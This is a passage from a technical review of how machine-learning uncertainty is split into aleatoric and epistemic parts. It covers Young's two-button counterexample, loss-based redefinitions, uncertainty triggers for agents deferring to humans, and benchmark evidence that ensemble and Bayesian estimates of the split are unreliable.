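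The left button's digits carry no information about J, so the learner still gives each value of J a probability of 50%. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, or log 2 in the natural units that Young uses. Anyone who knew J could predict the label with certainty, so the aleatoric part is zero. The mutual information is therefore 1 bit, and it stays there however many times someone presses the left button. Pressing the right button once reveals J and reduces the mutual information to zero.

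The mutual-information definition makes all of this uncertainty epistemic, which leaves the aleatoric part at zero. Under the more-data definition, the same uncertainty has to be aleatoric, because more training data would not reduce it and there is no other category, so no classification can satisfy both definitions. Anyone who keeps the more-data definition has to accept that one observation can remove aleatoric uncertainty, and anyone who keeps the mutual-information definition has to accept that training data will never reduce some epistemic uncertainty.

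Checking the learner's calibration would not reveal the difficulty, because over many such boxes the right button shows 1 about half the time, which matches a forecast of 50%.

The same thing happens when the label at X=1 is noisy. If it matches J only 90% of the time, the learner again has two candidate probabilities, 90% and 10%, and its epistemic uncertainty is 0.53 bits. Data from X=0 never change that uncertainty, but observations at X=1 do, and by Young's bound it is below 0.01 bits after ten of them.

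### Young's three-way split

Young concludes that nobody can call an uncertainty reducible without saying which data are on offer. The proposed replacement divides the epistemic part in two, which gives three kinds of uncertainty in all:

- Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if the learner knew J.
- *Sample-reducible* epistemic uncertainty is what more data from the same source would remove.
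- *Mechanism-reducible* epistemic uncertainty is what only data from a different source would remove.

To calculate the last two, let EU be the mutual information now, EU(same) the lowest level that any amount of further data from the training source could bring it to, and EU(wider) the lowest level achievable with a wider set of sources. Then

sample-reducible = EU − EU(same)

mechanism-reducible = EU(same) − EU(wider)

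Some simple cases show how the split works, with all figures in bits.

| What the learner must predict | Further data from the usual source | Aleatoric | More of the same would remove | Only different data would remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A toss of a coin known to be fair | Tosses of that coin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A toss of a coin that lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time | Tosses of that coin | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0 |
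| A toss of the same 90%-or-10% coin | Tosses of another coin | 0.47 | 0 | 0.53 |
| The digit behind the right button | Presses of the left button | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A total epistemic score can't distinguish the second row from the third. Young argues that such a score mixes up two recommendations, to collect more data and to collect different data. Haußmann and colleagues describe a similar case in physics, where a model is used in conditions unlike those it was trained in. They call that uncertainty epistemic, but note that more data from the original conditions don't remove it.

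The three kinds add up to the total only if the wider set of sources could remove all the epistemic uncertainty. If the right button is jammed and the factory kept no records, the learner still has a full bit of mutual information that nobody can reduce. An agent that used mutual information alone to decide when to defer would then ask for help that nobody can give.

The contradiction is exact only if the training data never include X=1. If they include it even occasionally, enough data will remove the uncertainty, and the more-data definition works again, but the amount needed can be very large. Suppose that one training example in a million comes from X=1, and that the label there is free of noise. The epistemic part, on average, is then 1 bit times the probability that the learner has never seen such an example. After 100,000 examples it is still about 0.90 bits, so a developer with that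 much data is in practice hardly better off than one whose data never include X=1. It falls to about 0.37 bits after a million examples and 0.00005 after ten million. Young proves that noisy labels behave similarly, and that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to how rare X=1 is.

### How more data can raise the epistemic part

Extra data from the usual source can even increase epistemic uncertainty. Young derives an exact formula for how much an observation Z reduces it, on average, when the learner already has data D and wants to predict Y:

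reduction = I(J; Z | D) − I(J; Z | Y, D)

The first term is how much Z reveals about the hidden variable J, and the second is how much Z would reveal about J to someone who already knew the answer Y. If Z reveals nothing about J by itself, the first term is zero, so the reduction cannot be positive.

An example of Young's, retold with coins, shows how it can be negative. Two people each toss a fair coin and cover it. The learner must predict the second coin, and J is the first. Knowing the first coin wouldn't help predict the second, so the mutual information is zero and the whole bit of uncertainty is aleatoric. Then someone who has looked at both coins tells the learner only whether they match. The learner still can't predict the second coin any better than before, but could now work it out if told the first, so the whole bit has become epistemic.

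The total uncertainty didn't change in this example. In general, new data can't raise it on average, so whenever the epistemic part rises on average, the aleatoric part must fall by at least as much. A rising epistemic score is therefore not evidence that forecasts are getting worse.

Young found a small rise of this kind in a simulation. The learner fits a smooth curve to noisy points between −3 and 3 and must predict its height at 4. The curve is one of two types, which behave identically inside the sampled range, but at 4 one type swings 25% more widely than the other. The learner can't tell from more points inside the range which type it has, but those points sharpen each type's forecast at 4, which makes the two forecasts easier to tell apart. As the number of points grew from 2 to 32, the epistemic part rose by about a quarter, from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).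 At 8, far outside the range, any change was too small to measure.

Young says that money spent on such data buys nothing at best. That is true of the epistemic part of the uncertainty, but the extra points still improve the forecast at 4 because they show where the curve is heading as it leaves the sampled range.

The formula also yields a test of whether the usual data carry any information about J. If they carry none, the epistemic part can't fall on average as they accumulate, so a significant fall shows that they carry some. The test detected this in all ten runs where the data could identify the type of curve, and gave no false positives in the ten where they couldn't. The lack of a significant fall proves little, however, because the epistemic part might be falling too slowly to notice. The test also needs a reliable figure for the epistemic part. A designer who wrote down the candidate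 models can calculate one, but the usual estimate for a trained network is the disagreement within an ensemble, which Young shows can be badly wrong.

### Does a relative boundary matter?

A boundary can depend on the modeller without being arbitrary, just as a train's speed depends on what it is measured against but is not a matter of opinion. Once a modeller has fixed the inputs, the candidate models and their prior weights, and the source of further data, the size of each part of the uncertainty follows by calculation. Young's three-way split is definite in this sense.

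Gruber and colleagues need to fix even less, because they define aleatoric uncertainty as the true variance of the outcome given the recorded inputs. That variance doesn't depend on anyone's choice of model, but nobody knows it, and estimating it requires choosing a model.

Li, in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, defends the distinction while accepting that the two kinds of uncertainty usually occur together. An engineer who designs a building for high winds treats the wind as random but estimates its statistics from historical records, and more records would improve those estimates. Li holds that engineers must state their assumptions clearly because the two kinds have fundamentally different meanings.

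These replies show that the boundary isn't arbitrary, but the modeller also has to fix what the learner treats as unknown, and mutual information depends on that choice. Young's hidden bit counts as epistemic because the learner has two candidates for the right button, one that always shows 0 and one that always shows 1. A learner whose only candidate is a button that shows random digits would make the same 50% forecast, but its mutual information would be zero and the whole bit would count as aleatoric.

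Another reply is that "reducible" always meant reducible in principle, by some data or other. Young agrees that this avoids the contradiction, but says that allowing any data brings back the mutual-information definition, so anyone who wants a different definition has to specify which data count. Young adds that few researchers would defend the strict more-data definition if asked, but that many rely on it in practice when they validate a method by showing that its epistemic estimate shrinks as the dataset grows. At least one widely used method has this shrinkage built into its formula.

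Young makes the same complaint about active learning, but it is less convincing there. In the two-button example, the standard mutual-information score is 1 bit for the right button and zero for the left. A program that can choose which button to press next would press the right one and resolve the uncertainty. This fails only if the right button isn't available, or if the program's designers respond to a high score by collecting more of the usual data.

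Physics may also include some chance that doesn't depend on anyone's model. Haußmann and colleagues accept that a die is random only to those who don't track its motion. But they point out that in standard quantum mechanics, the moment when a radioactive atom decays is random by physical law, and no richer model would make it predictable. They conclude that the aleatoric category combines chance that a better model could explain with chance that no model could. Their example counters the claim that all uncertainty is ignorance. But the distinction is of little help to an agent, because few of its decisions depend on radioactive decay and the standard decomposition treats both kinds of chance alike.

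### What a trigger has to state

Suppose an agent has to predict the right button's digit, and someone who knows the digit is standing nearby. If the agent's designers call uncertainty epistemic only when more training data reduce it, they will class the uncertainty about this digit as aleatoric. The agent will then guess and be wrong half the time, when one question would have given it the answer. An agent with a mutual-information trigger does better, because it asks. But it would ask just as readily if the bystander didn't know the digit, and it would never ask if the only hypothesis it considered were that the button shows random digits.

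A trigger therefore has to specify what could reduce the uncertainty. The mentor-calling agents with safety proofs already do this. When Cohen and colleagues' imitator asks for help, it sees what the demonstrator does in the current situation, which in Young's terms is an observation at X=1. That one demonstration can resolve a disagreement that more experience of familiar situations might never have resolved. The boundary is still relative for these agents, but this does no harm because their designers have fixed both the candidates and the source of data.

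An assistant that talks to users has no such fixed arrangement, so its designers must name the source themselves. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as whatever an available experiment could reduce, where an experiment can be as simple as a question to the user. If C is the user's possible clarification of a request x, the relevant quantity is

I(Y; C | x) = H(Y | x) − E[ H(Y | x, C) ]

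In the film question, suppose the user is equally likely to mean either of two countries with different release dates, and the assistant knows both dates. Asking which country the user means would reduce the entropy from 1 bit to zero. If the assistant lacks a fact that the user doesn't know either, asking would not reduce the entropy, though a search might still help.

The method still depends on the designers to think of and list the possible sources in advance, and on the assistant to predict roughly what each might reveal. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call uncertainty that the listed sources can't remove "effectively aleatoric" with respect to those sources. If the designers forgot to list the user as a source, the assistant would attribute its uncertainty about an unclear request to chance.

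## The proposal to replace the split with a decision and a source of data

Designers who must say which data could reduce an uncertainty may no longer need the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic". In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) propose dropping both labels and starting from a decision someone has to make and a way of collecting data. They object that researchers use the two words for at least four quantities: how uncertain a model is, how much of that uncertainty more data would remove, how accurate the model is, and how widely the data vary.

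A fair coin shows how much these quantities can differ. Suppose a forecaster starts with every bias equally likely and sees one toss land heads. The forecaster now gives heads a 67% chance on the next toss. The table measures the forecast's accuracy by its average penalty over real tosses, where the penalty for each toss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the result. A lower penalty is better.

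| Quantity after one head | Bits |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the forecast | 0.92 |
| Fall in that entropy after endless further tosses | −0.08 |
| Average penalty on real tosses | 1.08 |
| Entropy of the real tosses | 1 |
| Aleatoric part in the standard decomposition | 0.72 |
| Epistemic part in the standard decomposition | 0.20 |

The formula gives 0.72 bits for the aleatoric part. People describe that part as the noise in the data, or as the uncertainty that would remain after endless data, and both of those are 1 bit here. From the epistemic part, one would expect more tosses to remove 0.20 bits, but the forecaster's entropy will end up 0.08 bits higher, because the forecast will move from 67% to 50%.

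Bickford Smith and colleagues trace the confusion to the work that made the terms popular, including Kendall and Gal's. They count four distinct quantities called "aleatoric" and three called "epistemic", some of which coincide only in special cases.

### Uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action

Their alternative begins with an action, a, and something unknown that affects how well it turns out, z. A loss ℓ(a, z) measures the cost of taking the action when z is the truth. After n observations the model has beliefs p_n about z. The best action under those beliefs is the one with the lowest expected loss, and that lowest expected loss is the uncertainty:

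h[p_n] = min over actions a of E[ ℓ(a, z) ]

Suppose a delivery robot believes there is a 20% chance that a bridge is closed. Driving to a closed bridge would waste 60 minutes, and taking the detour when the bridge is open would waste 10. The expected loss is 12 minutes for the bridge and 8 for the detour, so the robot should take the detour, and its uncertainty is the expected loss of that choice, 8 minutes. A second robot has the same beliefs but would waste only 10 minutes at a closed bridge. It should try the bridge, and its uncertainty is 2 minutes. Both robots' beliefs have an entropy of 0.72 bits.

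Variance and entropy are special cases of this definition. If the action is to name a number and the loss is the squared error, the expected loss is the variance of the beliefs plus the squared distance between the number and their mean. The best choice is the mean, and the expected loss is then the variance. If the action is to announce a probability distribution and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the expected loss is the entropy of the beliefs plus a penalty for announcing anything other than those beliefs. The best choice is to announce the beliefs themselves, and the expected loss is then the entropy. The two coin models at 90% and 10% have an epistemic share of 64% in variance and 53% in bits, and both figures are correct because they apply to different decisions.

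In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) tested whether choosing the uncertainty measure to match the loss helps. One loss they used, zero-one loss, counts only whether a single guess is right. Two models that give heads probabilities of 90% and 60% both recommend guessing heads, so they leave no epistemic uncertainty under this loss, even though their mutual information is 0.09 bits.

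Matching the measure to the loss worked on two of the three tasks. When a program could decline the hardest cases, total uncertainty ranked the cases best when it used the same loss that the researchers used to score the program. When a program chose which images to label next and the researchers counted its mistakes, the zero-one epistemic measure did best, ahead of mutual information. On the third task, detecting images from an unfamiliar dataset, mutual information did best. With an ensemble, it ranked an unfamiliar image above a familiar one 86% of the time on one dataset, against 76% for the zero-one measure. That task has no obvious loss to match, so the researchers had to find the best measure by experiment.

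### Reducible by which data, and for which learner

Bickford Smith and colleagues define reducible uncertainty as the expected fall in h when the learner gets m more observations:

EUR(π, m) = h[p_n] − E[ h[p_(n+m)] ]

Here π is the policy for collecting data, and the average is over the data that policy would actually produce. If m grows without limit, the expected fall is the reducible part of the uncertainty, and the rest is irreducible. Both parts are definite once we specify a loss, a learning method and a policy.

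Suppose the first robot can listen to a traffic report that is right 90% of the time. It would take the detour if the bridge is reported closed and cross the bridge if it is reported open. It would then have an 8% chance of a needless 10-minute detour and a 2% chance of wasting 60 minutes at a closed bridge, for an expected loss of 2 minutes. The report therefore reduces the uncertainty by 6 minutes. A report about unrelated roads would not reduce it.

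The definition also removes the contradiction in Young's two-button example, because the policy specifies which buttons the learner can press.

How much uncertainty is reducible also depends on the learning method. A learner that considers only coins of fixed bias cannot learn to predict the mentor who strictly alternates between heads and tails, but a learner that also looks at the previous choice will soon predict perfectly. The two learners differ in how much of their uncertainty is reducible, so nobody has to decide whether the first learner's uncertainty is "really" aleatoric.

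Mutual information requires a set of candidate models and exact Bayesian updating, but the new definition applies to any method that turns data into a forecast, including a language model that learns from examples in its prompt. The long-run answer is independent of the policy only under strict conditions, such as a correct set of candidates, exact updating, and data from across the input space.

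### Mutual information as an estimate

Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that mutual information is an estimate of the long-run fall in entropy. If endless data would single out one candidate model, the learner's final entropy would be the entropy of that candidate's forecast. The learner doesn't know which candidate that will be, so it averages the candidates' entropies over the posterior, which gives the best estimate under squared error. Subtracting this average from the current entropy gives the mutual information. The proof doesn't show that the estimate is accurate, because its accuracy depends on the posterior.

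They measured the error on two problems where the posterior can be computed exactly. One used tosses of a fair coin, and the other used draws from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. In both, endless data would lead the learner to the truth, so any error comes from having too little data. They computed the squared error after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations and averaged it over 50 random runs. Mutual information could be a poor estimate of the long-run fall when data were scarce, but it improved as data accumulated. It was a better estimate of how much the learner would actually learn about the parameters from the next observation.

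The next table shows the coin example for one possible record of each size, with every bias equally likely at the start. All figures are in bits.

| Tosses so far | Mutual information | Real expected gain about the bias from the next toss | Real long-run fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 0.197 | 0.123 | −0.082 |
| 6 heads in 10 | 0.058 | 0.054 | −0.020 |
| 55 heads in 100 | 0.0070 | 0.0069 | −0.0069 |
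| 510 heads in 1,000 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | −0.0003 |

The errors arise because the learner has to imagine future tosses using its own beliefs. After one head, it gives the next toss a two-in-three chance of landing heads, which is somewhat wrong. Its more serious error is to expect that the coin will eventually prove lopsided, and so easier to predict than a fair one.

This result made the success of mutual information in active learning puzzling. In the active-learning experiments that Bickford Smith and colleagues report, the total entropy of the forecast tended to estimate the long-run fall better than mutual information did. Yet programs that chose their training examples by mutual information made better predictions than programs that chose by total entropy. If mutual information worked by measuring the long-run fall, the programs that used total entropy should have made the better predictions.

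They suggest that a program choosing its next label depends on what it will learn in the short run, which mutual information tracks more closely. This is plausible, but they measured short-run error only on the coin and the normal distribution, and they don't claim the result is general.

Another, simpler reason both findings can hold is that choosing data requires only a ranking. Suppose a program can toss either a coin known to be fair or a second coin, whose chance of heads is 90% under one model and 10% under another. The second coin has been tossed once and landed heads. Total entropy is 1 bit for the fair coin and 0.68 bits for the second, so a program that picks the coin with the higher entropy will toss the fair one and learn nothing. Mutual information is zero for the fair coin and 0.21 bits for the second, so a program that picks by mutual information will toss the coin it can learn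 from. A score can misjudge how much there is to learn from each option and still rank the options correctly. An agent that defers whenever its score passes a fixed threshold has less room for error, because a score that is too high or too low changes how often it asks for help.

### Unclear requests, follow-up questions and explanations

Kirchhof and colleagues propose a different replacement, aimed at assistants that talk to people. They want research on three practical problems rather than a better formula.

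One is the unclear request. An assistant may not know which task the user has in mind, so its forecast of the right response y to a message x is a mixture over possible tasks t:

P(y | x) = sum over t of P(y | t) × P(t | x)

The task may also be clear but missing some detail, as in the question about the first Harry Potter film. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google queries were ambiguous in some way like this.

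Kirchhof and colleagues call the use of follow-up questions *interactive learning*. It resembles active learning, except that the answer is used only for the current request and comes from a user who may not know it. The assistant therefore has to judge what the user is likely to know and when to stop asking. It can fail by asking so many questions that the user gives up, by writing a long answer to cover every possible reading, or by guessing without saying so. They suggest that estimates of mutual information, a measure already used with the epistemic/aleatoric split, could help the assistant choose the best question.

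The remaining proposal is that an assistant should explain in words whatever uncertainty is left. It could describe the competing answers and explain why it can't decide between them and what would settle the question. The list of answers should be as short as possible while still covering the likely ones. The list should also reflect the model's own uncertainty, since a model could easily recite possibilities that were common in its training data instead.

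Kirchhof and colleagues concede that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty still matter during training, especially for choosing which examples to label. They also concede that ordinary training on past conversations could largely teach an assistant when to ask, if the conversations are standardised and plentiful, as in some customer service. And they prefer a number to an explanation when the recipient is another program, for example one that declines to answer when the number is below a threshold. A trigger for deference is usually such a program. An explanation could help the human who takes over, but something still has to decide whether to hand over.

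### What remains hard to know

Nobody can observe what endless data would do to a model's uncertainty, so Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating the effect of a limited number of new observations. But the agent must usually simulate those observations with its own model, and must often approximate how it would learn from them. The learner that considers only coins of fixed bias would simulate the alternating mentor's choices as random and conclude that it had almost nothing to gain from more data. That conclusion is correct for this learner, but it doesn't show that a better learner would predict the mentor perfectly. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore insist on checking forecasts against something outside the model, and warn that uncertainty alone is not a reliable sign of whether to trust a forecast.

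The loss may be unknown too. The paper acknowledges this and mentions standard default losses and random losses as options. This is a bigger problem for an agent that might defer, because one reason to consult people is to find out what they want.

The framework can handle this if the unknown z includes the user's preferences. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether a closed bridge would waste 60 minutes or 10, and thinks each equally likely. It should try the bridge, with an expected loss of 7 minutes. Learning the right figure first would cut the expected loss to 5 minutes, so that information is worth 2 minutes even though it contains nothing about the bridge. But someone has to supply the robot's initial beliefs about the loss, and a bad guess would distort every later figure.

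*Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) applies the loss-based definition to language models. It defines a measure of dissimilarity suited to the task, then finds the response with the lowest average dissimilarity from the model's possible responses. That lowest average is the uncertainty. If it is high, the model's responses must on average be far from the correct one, whatever that is. Low uncertainty doesn't show that the responses are close to correct, because a model that always gave the same wrong answer would have an uncertainty of zero.

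### What is new and what is renamed

The idea that the split is relative is older than the proposal to replace it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman wrote in 2019 that the two kinds of uncertainty are not "absolute notions". Hofman and colleagues keep both terms but define them in terms of the loss function.

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, go further and derive the old terms from the choice of a loss. They imagine outcomes drawn from a model's forecast and score the true distribution against them. The average loss then splits into three parts:

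average loss = bias + disagreement between models + average entropy of the models

Under log loss, the disagreement is the mutual information, and the average entropy is the standard aleatoric part. The bias is how far the averaged forecast is from the truth, so nobody can compute it from the models alone.

Alamri and colleagues also show that whether the disagreement counts as epistemic depends on what the designer plans to deploy. With the coin models at 90% and 10%, a designer who plans to deploy one of them has 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty about which one to choose. If the designer plans to deploy their average instead, there is no choice left to make, and the same 0.53 bits become part of the 1 bit of entropy in the averaged forecast.

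The split can still be useful once someone has chosen a loss. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, study a program that may decline cases. Let A be the loss that even the best possible predictor would suffer on a case, and E the extra loss that this program would suffer. The program should answer as many cases as it can while keeping both its average loss and its average extra loss within set limits. They prove that the best rule is to decline a case when

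(1 − λ) × A + λ × E

is above a threshold, where λ is between 1/2 and 1 and depends on the limits. At 1/2 the rule uses total uncertainty, and at 1 it uses epistemic uncertainty alone.

For instance, a guess about a fair coin has an unavoidable error rate of 50% and no extra error. A difficult image might have an unavoidable error rate of 10% and an extra 30% because the program is poorly trained. The program would decline the coin first with λ at 1/2 and the image first with λ at 1. A trigger based only on epistemic uncertainty is therefore right for limiting avoidable error but not total error.

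Paplhám and colleagues also compared 14 ways of estimating uncertainty. They used data that several people had labelled, so that they could estimate A and E. Some methods that ranked at the top for one task ranked at the bottom for another.

In the textbook case, the replacement only changes the name. If the loss is log loss, the learner updates exactly, and unlimited data would single out one candidate, then the long-run reduction the learner expects from its own simulations equals the mutual information. The measure of clarifying questions that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use is also the expected reduction under log loss, but from a single question.

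The new definition adds something when some mistakes are worse than others, when only some data are available, or when the learner has no posterior. It also gives an answer in units that a designer can use. The traffic report is worth 6 minutes to the robot, so the robot should wait for it if the delay is shorter than that. Knowing that the entropy is 0.72 bits, or that the uncertainty is "epistemic", would not be enough to work out how long to wait.

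## Whether ensembles and Bayesian approximations recover the split

An agent that defers when its epistemic uncertainty is high needs to measure that uncertainty. Designers of neural networks usually estimate it by computing mutual information from an ensemble or an approximate posterior. The estimate can be misleading because mutual information may be the wrong measure, even when computed from an exact posterior, or because the approximation may estimate it poorly.

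### Which belief is more ignorant?

Suppose two forecasters are predicting the next toss of a coin. The all-or-nothing forecaster believes that the coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, and gives each possibility a 50% chance. The open-minded forecaster thinks every bias from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Both give heads a probability of 50%, so each has a total uncertainty of 1 bit, but the mutual information is 1 bit for the all-or-nothing forecaster and about 0.28 bits for the open-minded one.

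Wimmer and colleagues objected to this ranking in 2023. They hold that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should be highest for a uniform belief over all the probabilities, because that belief is complete ignorance. The all-or-nothing forecaster has already ruled out every bias between the two extremes. Kirsch's *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) defends mutual information, which ranks the all-or-nothing forecaster higher, because it measures how much further data could reduce the uncertainty of a prediction. Researchers use it to choose experiments for the same reason.

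For deference, the ranking that matters shows where help would do the most good. The table gives each forecaster's chance of wrongly guessing the next toss, given various kinds of help.

| Help before guessing | All-or-nothing | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Seeing one practice toss | 0% | 33% |
| Seeing three practice tosses | 0% | 30% |
| Learning the coin's exact bias | 0% | 25% |
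| Learning how the toss itself will land | 0% | 0% |

Seeing a practice toss or learning the coin's exact bias helps the all-or-nothing forecaster more than the open-minded one, so the ranking Kirsch defends is better when the agent can ask about the coin before it has to act. Wimmer and colleagues' ranking is better for judging how much is left to learn, which a designer would want to know when deciding how long to keep a supervisor available. The all-or-nothing forecaster has nothing left to learn after one toss, whereas the open-minded one could go on learning for hundreds.

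Neither ranking helps if the person on call already knows the answer. Both forecasters then gain the same 50 percentage points, and only total uncertainty matters.

These figures also depend on the assumption that one of each forecaster's candidates is true. If the coin is fair, the all-or-nothing forecaster will be certain after one toss and wrong about half the time from then on. The open-minded forecaster will gradually discover that the coin is fair. So mutual information is a reasonable guide to when a question is worth asking, provided the candidates include something close to the truth.

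### How a trained network produces the two numbers

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks, often five, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The standard decomposition splits the uncertainty in their forecasts into an aleatoric estimate and an epistemic one.

Approximate Bayesian methods use the same arithmetic but need less computation to produce their members. The *Laplace approximation* puts a bell curve around the weights of one trained network, narrow where a small change would spoil the fit to the data and wide where it wouldn't. *SWAG* saves copies of the weights at intervals late in training and fits a bell curve to the copies. Each method then draws sets of weights from its curve and treats them as ensemble members.

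None of these procedures checks that the members are spread as widely as a true posterior. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) point out in *JUCAL* that the spread depends on settings such as the learning rate, batch size and regularisation strength, which designers choose for other reasons. Experts also disagree about whether each member should be trained on all the data or a random resample, and resampling increases the spread.

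### Two estimates that rise and fall together

In the largest direct test, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) reimplemented 19 methods and evaluated them on 13 tasks. They used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10, a smaller image dataset. On ImageNet they gave every method the same pretrained network, trained it for 50 passes through the data, and repeated the best configuration with five random seeds.

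Twelve of the methods produce both an aleatoric and an epistemic estimate. If the two estimates measure different things, they should often rank the images differently, but they rarely did. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between them ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across the twelve methods, where 1 means an identical order. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

Some of this correlation is unavoidable. Neither part can be larger than the total, so both must be close to zero on an easy image that the averaged forecast gets right with near certainty. The dataset also contributes, because ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet and the networks have therefore trained on fewer of them. To estimate how much correlation to expect, Mucsányi and colleagues replaced the aleatoric estimate with a measure of how much human annotators disagreed about each photograph. Its correlation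 with the networks' epistemic estimates was never above 0.45, so most of the observed correlation must come from the estimates themselves. The researchers suspect this happens because both estimates come from the same set of outputs.

Mucsányi and colleagues then tested each estimate on the task it should suit. Epistemic uncertainty should be high on unfamiliar inputs, so they mixed normal photographs with digitally corrupted ones and checked which got the higher scores. Aleatoric uncertainty should be high where people disagree about the label. But the aleatoric estimate was almost always better than the epistemic one at detecting corrupted photographs, and the epistemic estimate predicted disagreement among annotators notably well. An agent that defers to a human when this epistemic estimate is high would therefore often defer on pictures whose labels humans disagree about.

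Mucsányi and colleagues did find one pair of estimates with a rank correlation of only 0.15. The aleatoric estimate was the uncertainty of a single ordinary network, and the epistemic estimate was a *Mahalanobis score*, which measures how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation. The score was best at detecting corrupted photographs and did not correlate with annotator disagreement. However, it was the only method trained on photographs as corrupted as those in the test, and its lead disappeared when the corruption was one level worse.

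An agent that only has to hand over its likely mistakes may not need an estimate of either epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. When the networks could decline to classify the photographs they were least sure of, almost all the methods did about as well as the ordinary network. Most also scored within 0.014 of the ordinary network at telling right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Evidential* networks, which output a distribution over probabilities directly, did better but classified the photographs less accurately.

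Both datasets were for image classification, and the networks had trained on plenty of data, which leaves little epistemic uncertainty. The correlations might be lower for a network trained on less data.

### Networks that agree too much

Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, found that the epistemic estimate can be far too small. They tested deep ensembles, dropout and evidential networks. More training data should lower the estimate, and a larger network should raise it, because more settings of the weights will fit the same data. The estimates mostly fell with more data, though the researchers found what they call "blatant counter-examples". But the estimates also fell as the networks got larger, when they should have risen.

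Fellaji and colleagues support the expectation about data with a proof that mutual information can't rise on average as data accumulate. The proof assumes that the average is over the data the model itself expects and that outcomes are independent once the parameters are known. Young's example of a curve whose epistemic uncertainty rises with more data doesn't conflict with the proof, because it doesn't meet the second condition. The only unknown parameter in that example was the type of curve, and someone who knew the type still wouldn't know the curve, so points on it would remain informative about each other. For a network whose weights determine everything except the noise, a steady rise in mutual information is a sign of a bad approximation, which is also how Fellaji and colleagues explain it.

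The expectation that a larger model will report more epistemic uncertainty is weaker, because even an exact posterior can violate it. If a forecaster knows that a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and considers both equally likely, the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If the forecaster knows less and considers every bias equally likely, the mutual information falls to 0.28 bits, even though the larger model contains the smaller one. A low estimate from a large network is therefore suspicious but doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

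Kirsch, who found the same pattern in wide networks, suggests that a large network already averages over many smaller ones inside itself. An ensemble made of smaller ensembles shows the effect. Suppose each network gives heads either 90% or 10%, with equal probability. Single networks disagree by 0.53 bits. The averages of groups of 64 networks are all close to 50% and disagree by only about 0.007 bits, although nobody has learned anything about the coin. The rest of the disagreement is within the groups, so a designer who compares only the group averages won't see it.

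Kirsch demonstrated this with 24 image networks trained on CIFAR-10. As the groups of networks grew, their disagreement on photographs of house numbers, which they had never trained on, shrank towards zero, and they slowly became worse at recognising those photographs as unfamiliar. Mutual information also fell when Kirsch widened single networks that read handwritten digits, although their accuracy stayed the same and they became slightly better at telling digits from pictures of clothing. The ranking of inputs was preserved, but because the values were lower, a deference threshold tuned on a small network might almost never be reached on a large one. Kirsch presents the internal averaging as a hypothesis and accepts that there may be other explanations.

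### Agreement in graph networks

In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) found the same collapse in a different kind of network. Graph neural networks process connected data, such as roads or molecules, by repeatedly combining each point's information with that of its neighbours. Across eight datasets, the members of an ensemble barely disagreed.

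In computer vision, an ensemble typically gives the correct answer about 20% more probability than a single network does. Vieira and colleagues found a gain of under 1% for graph classification and usually around 5% for predicting quantities. Most of that gain came from averaging the members' central predictions, not from a better estimate of uncertainty. Ensembles of ten did no better than ensembles of five. For two of the datasets, they also tested on data unlike the training data, where errors grew but the gain from the ensemble stayed below 3%.

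Tests on traffic speeds in a road network show that the limits the data place on neural networks' predictions explain at most part of why those predictions agree. Vieira and colleagues scored each method by its average penalty, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability density the method gave to the true speed.

| Method | Average penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| The same forecast for every road | 1.37 |
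| One graph network | 2.51 |
| Ensemble of five graph networks | 2.39 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 |
| Gaussian process on the road network | 0.98 |

The ensemble predicted speeds more accurately than the constant forecast but was so overconfident that its penalty was far worse. The *Gaussian process*, a method that computes an exact posterior over smooth functions, became less certain further from the roads with known speeds, while the ensemble was confident almost everywhere.

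Vieira and colleagues prove a limit on how much such networks can disagree. If all the members fit the known points exactly, then

total variance between members ≤ (ρ − E) / λ

Here ρ is how much the predictions are allowed to vary between neighbours, E is the least variation that still fits the known points, and λ is small if some points are poorly connected to the known ones. Two members that agree at the known points, and whose predictions change little from neighbour to neighbour, cannot differ much elsewhere. Combining information from neighbours tends to make predictions smooth, which keeps ρ small. Averaging the members' weights into one network generally made it worse than a single member, so the weights do differ, even though the members have learned nearly the same function.

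The bound concerns smoothness and barely constrains how members are chosen within the limit. The Bayesian graph network was the same general type of model as the ensemble's members and still beat the constant forecast, so the smoothness doesn't rule out a useful estimate.

### Why good training removes the disagreement

Young proves that, under some conditions, an ensemble must collapse, meaning that its members converge on the same forecast. The main condition is that a single forecast minimises the average loss and every member gets closer to it as training continues. The theorem applies to networks trained on many related problems, including those that learn a new task from examples in their input.

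The noisy version of Young's two buttons shows how this happens. The right button shows 1 on either 90% or 10% of presses, depending on the box. For a learner that sees only the left button, the epistemic uncertainty stays at 0.53 bits, or 0.368 nats. A network trained on many boxes learns to give 1 a probability of 50%, because that is the best prediction it can make. Every other member of the ensemble learns the same prediction, so they all agree.

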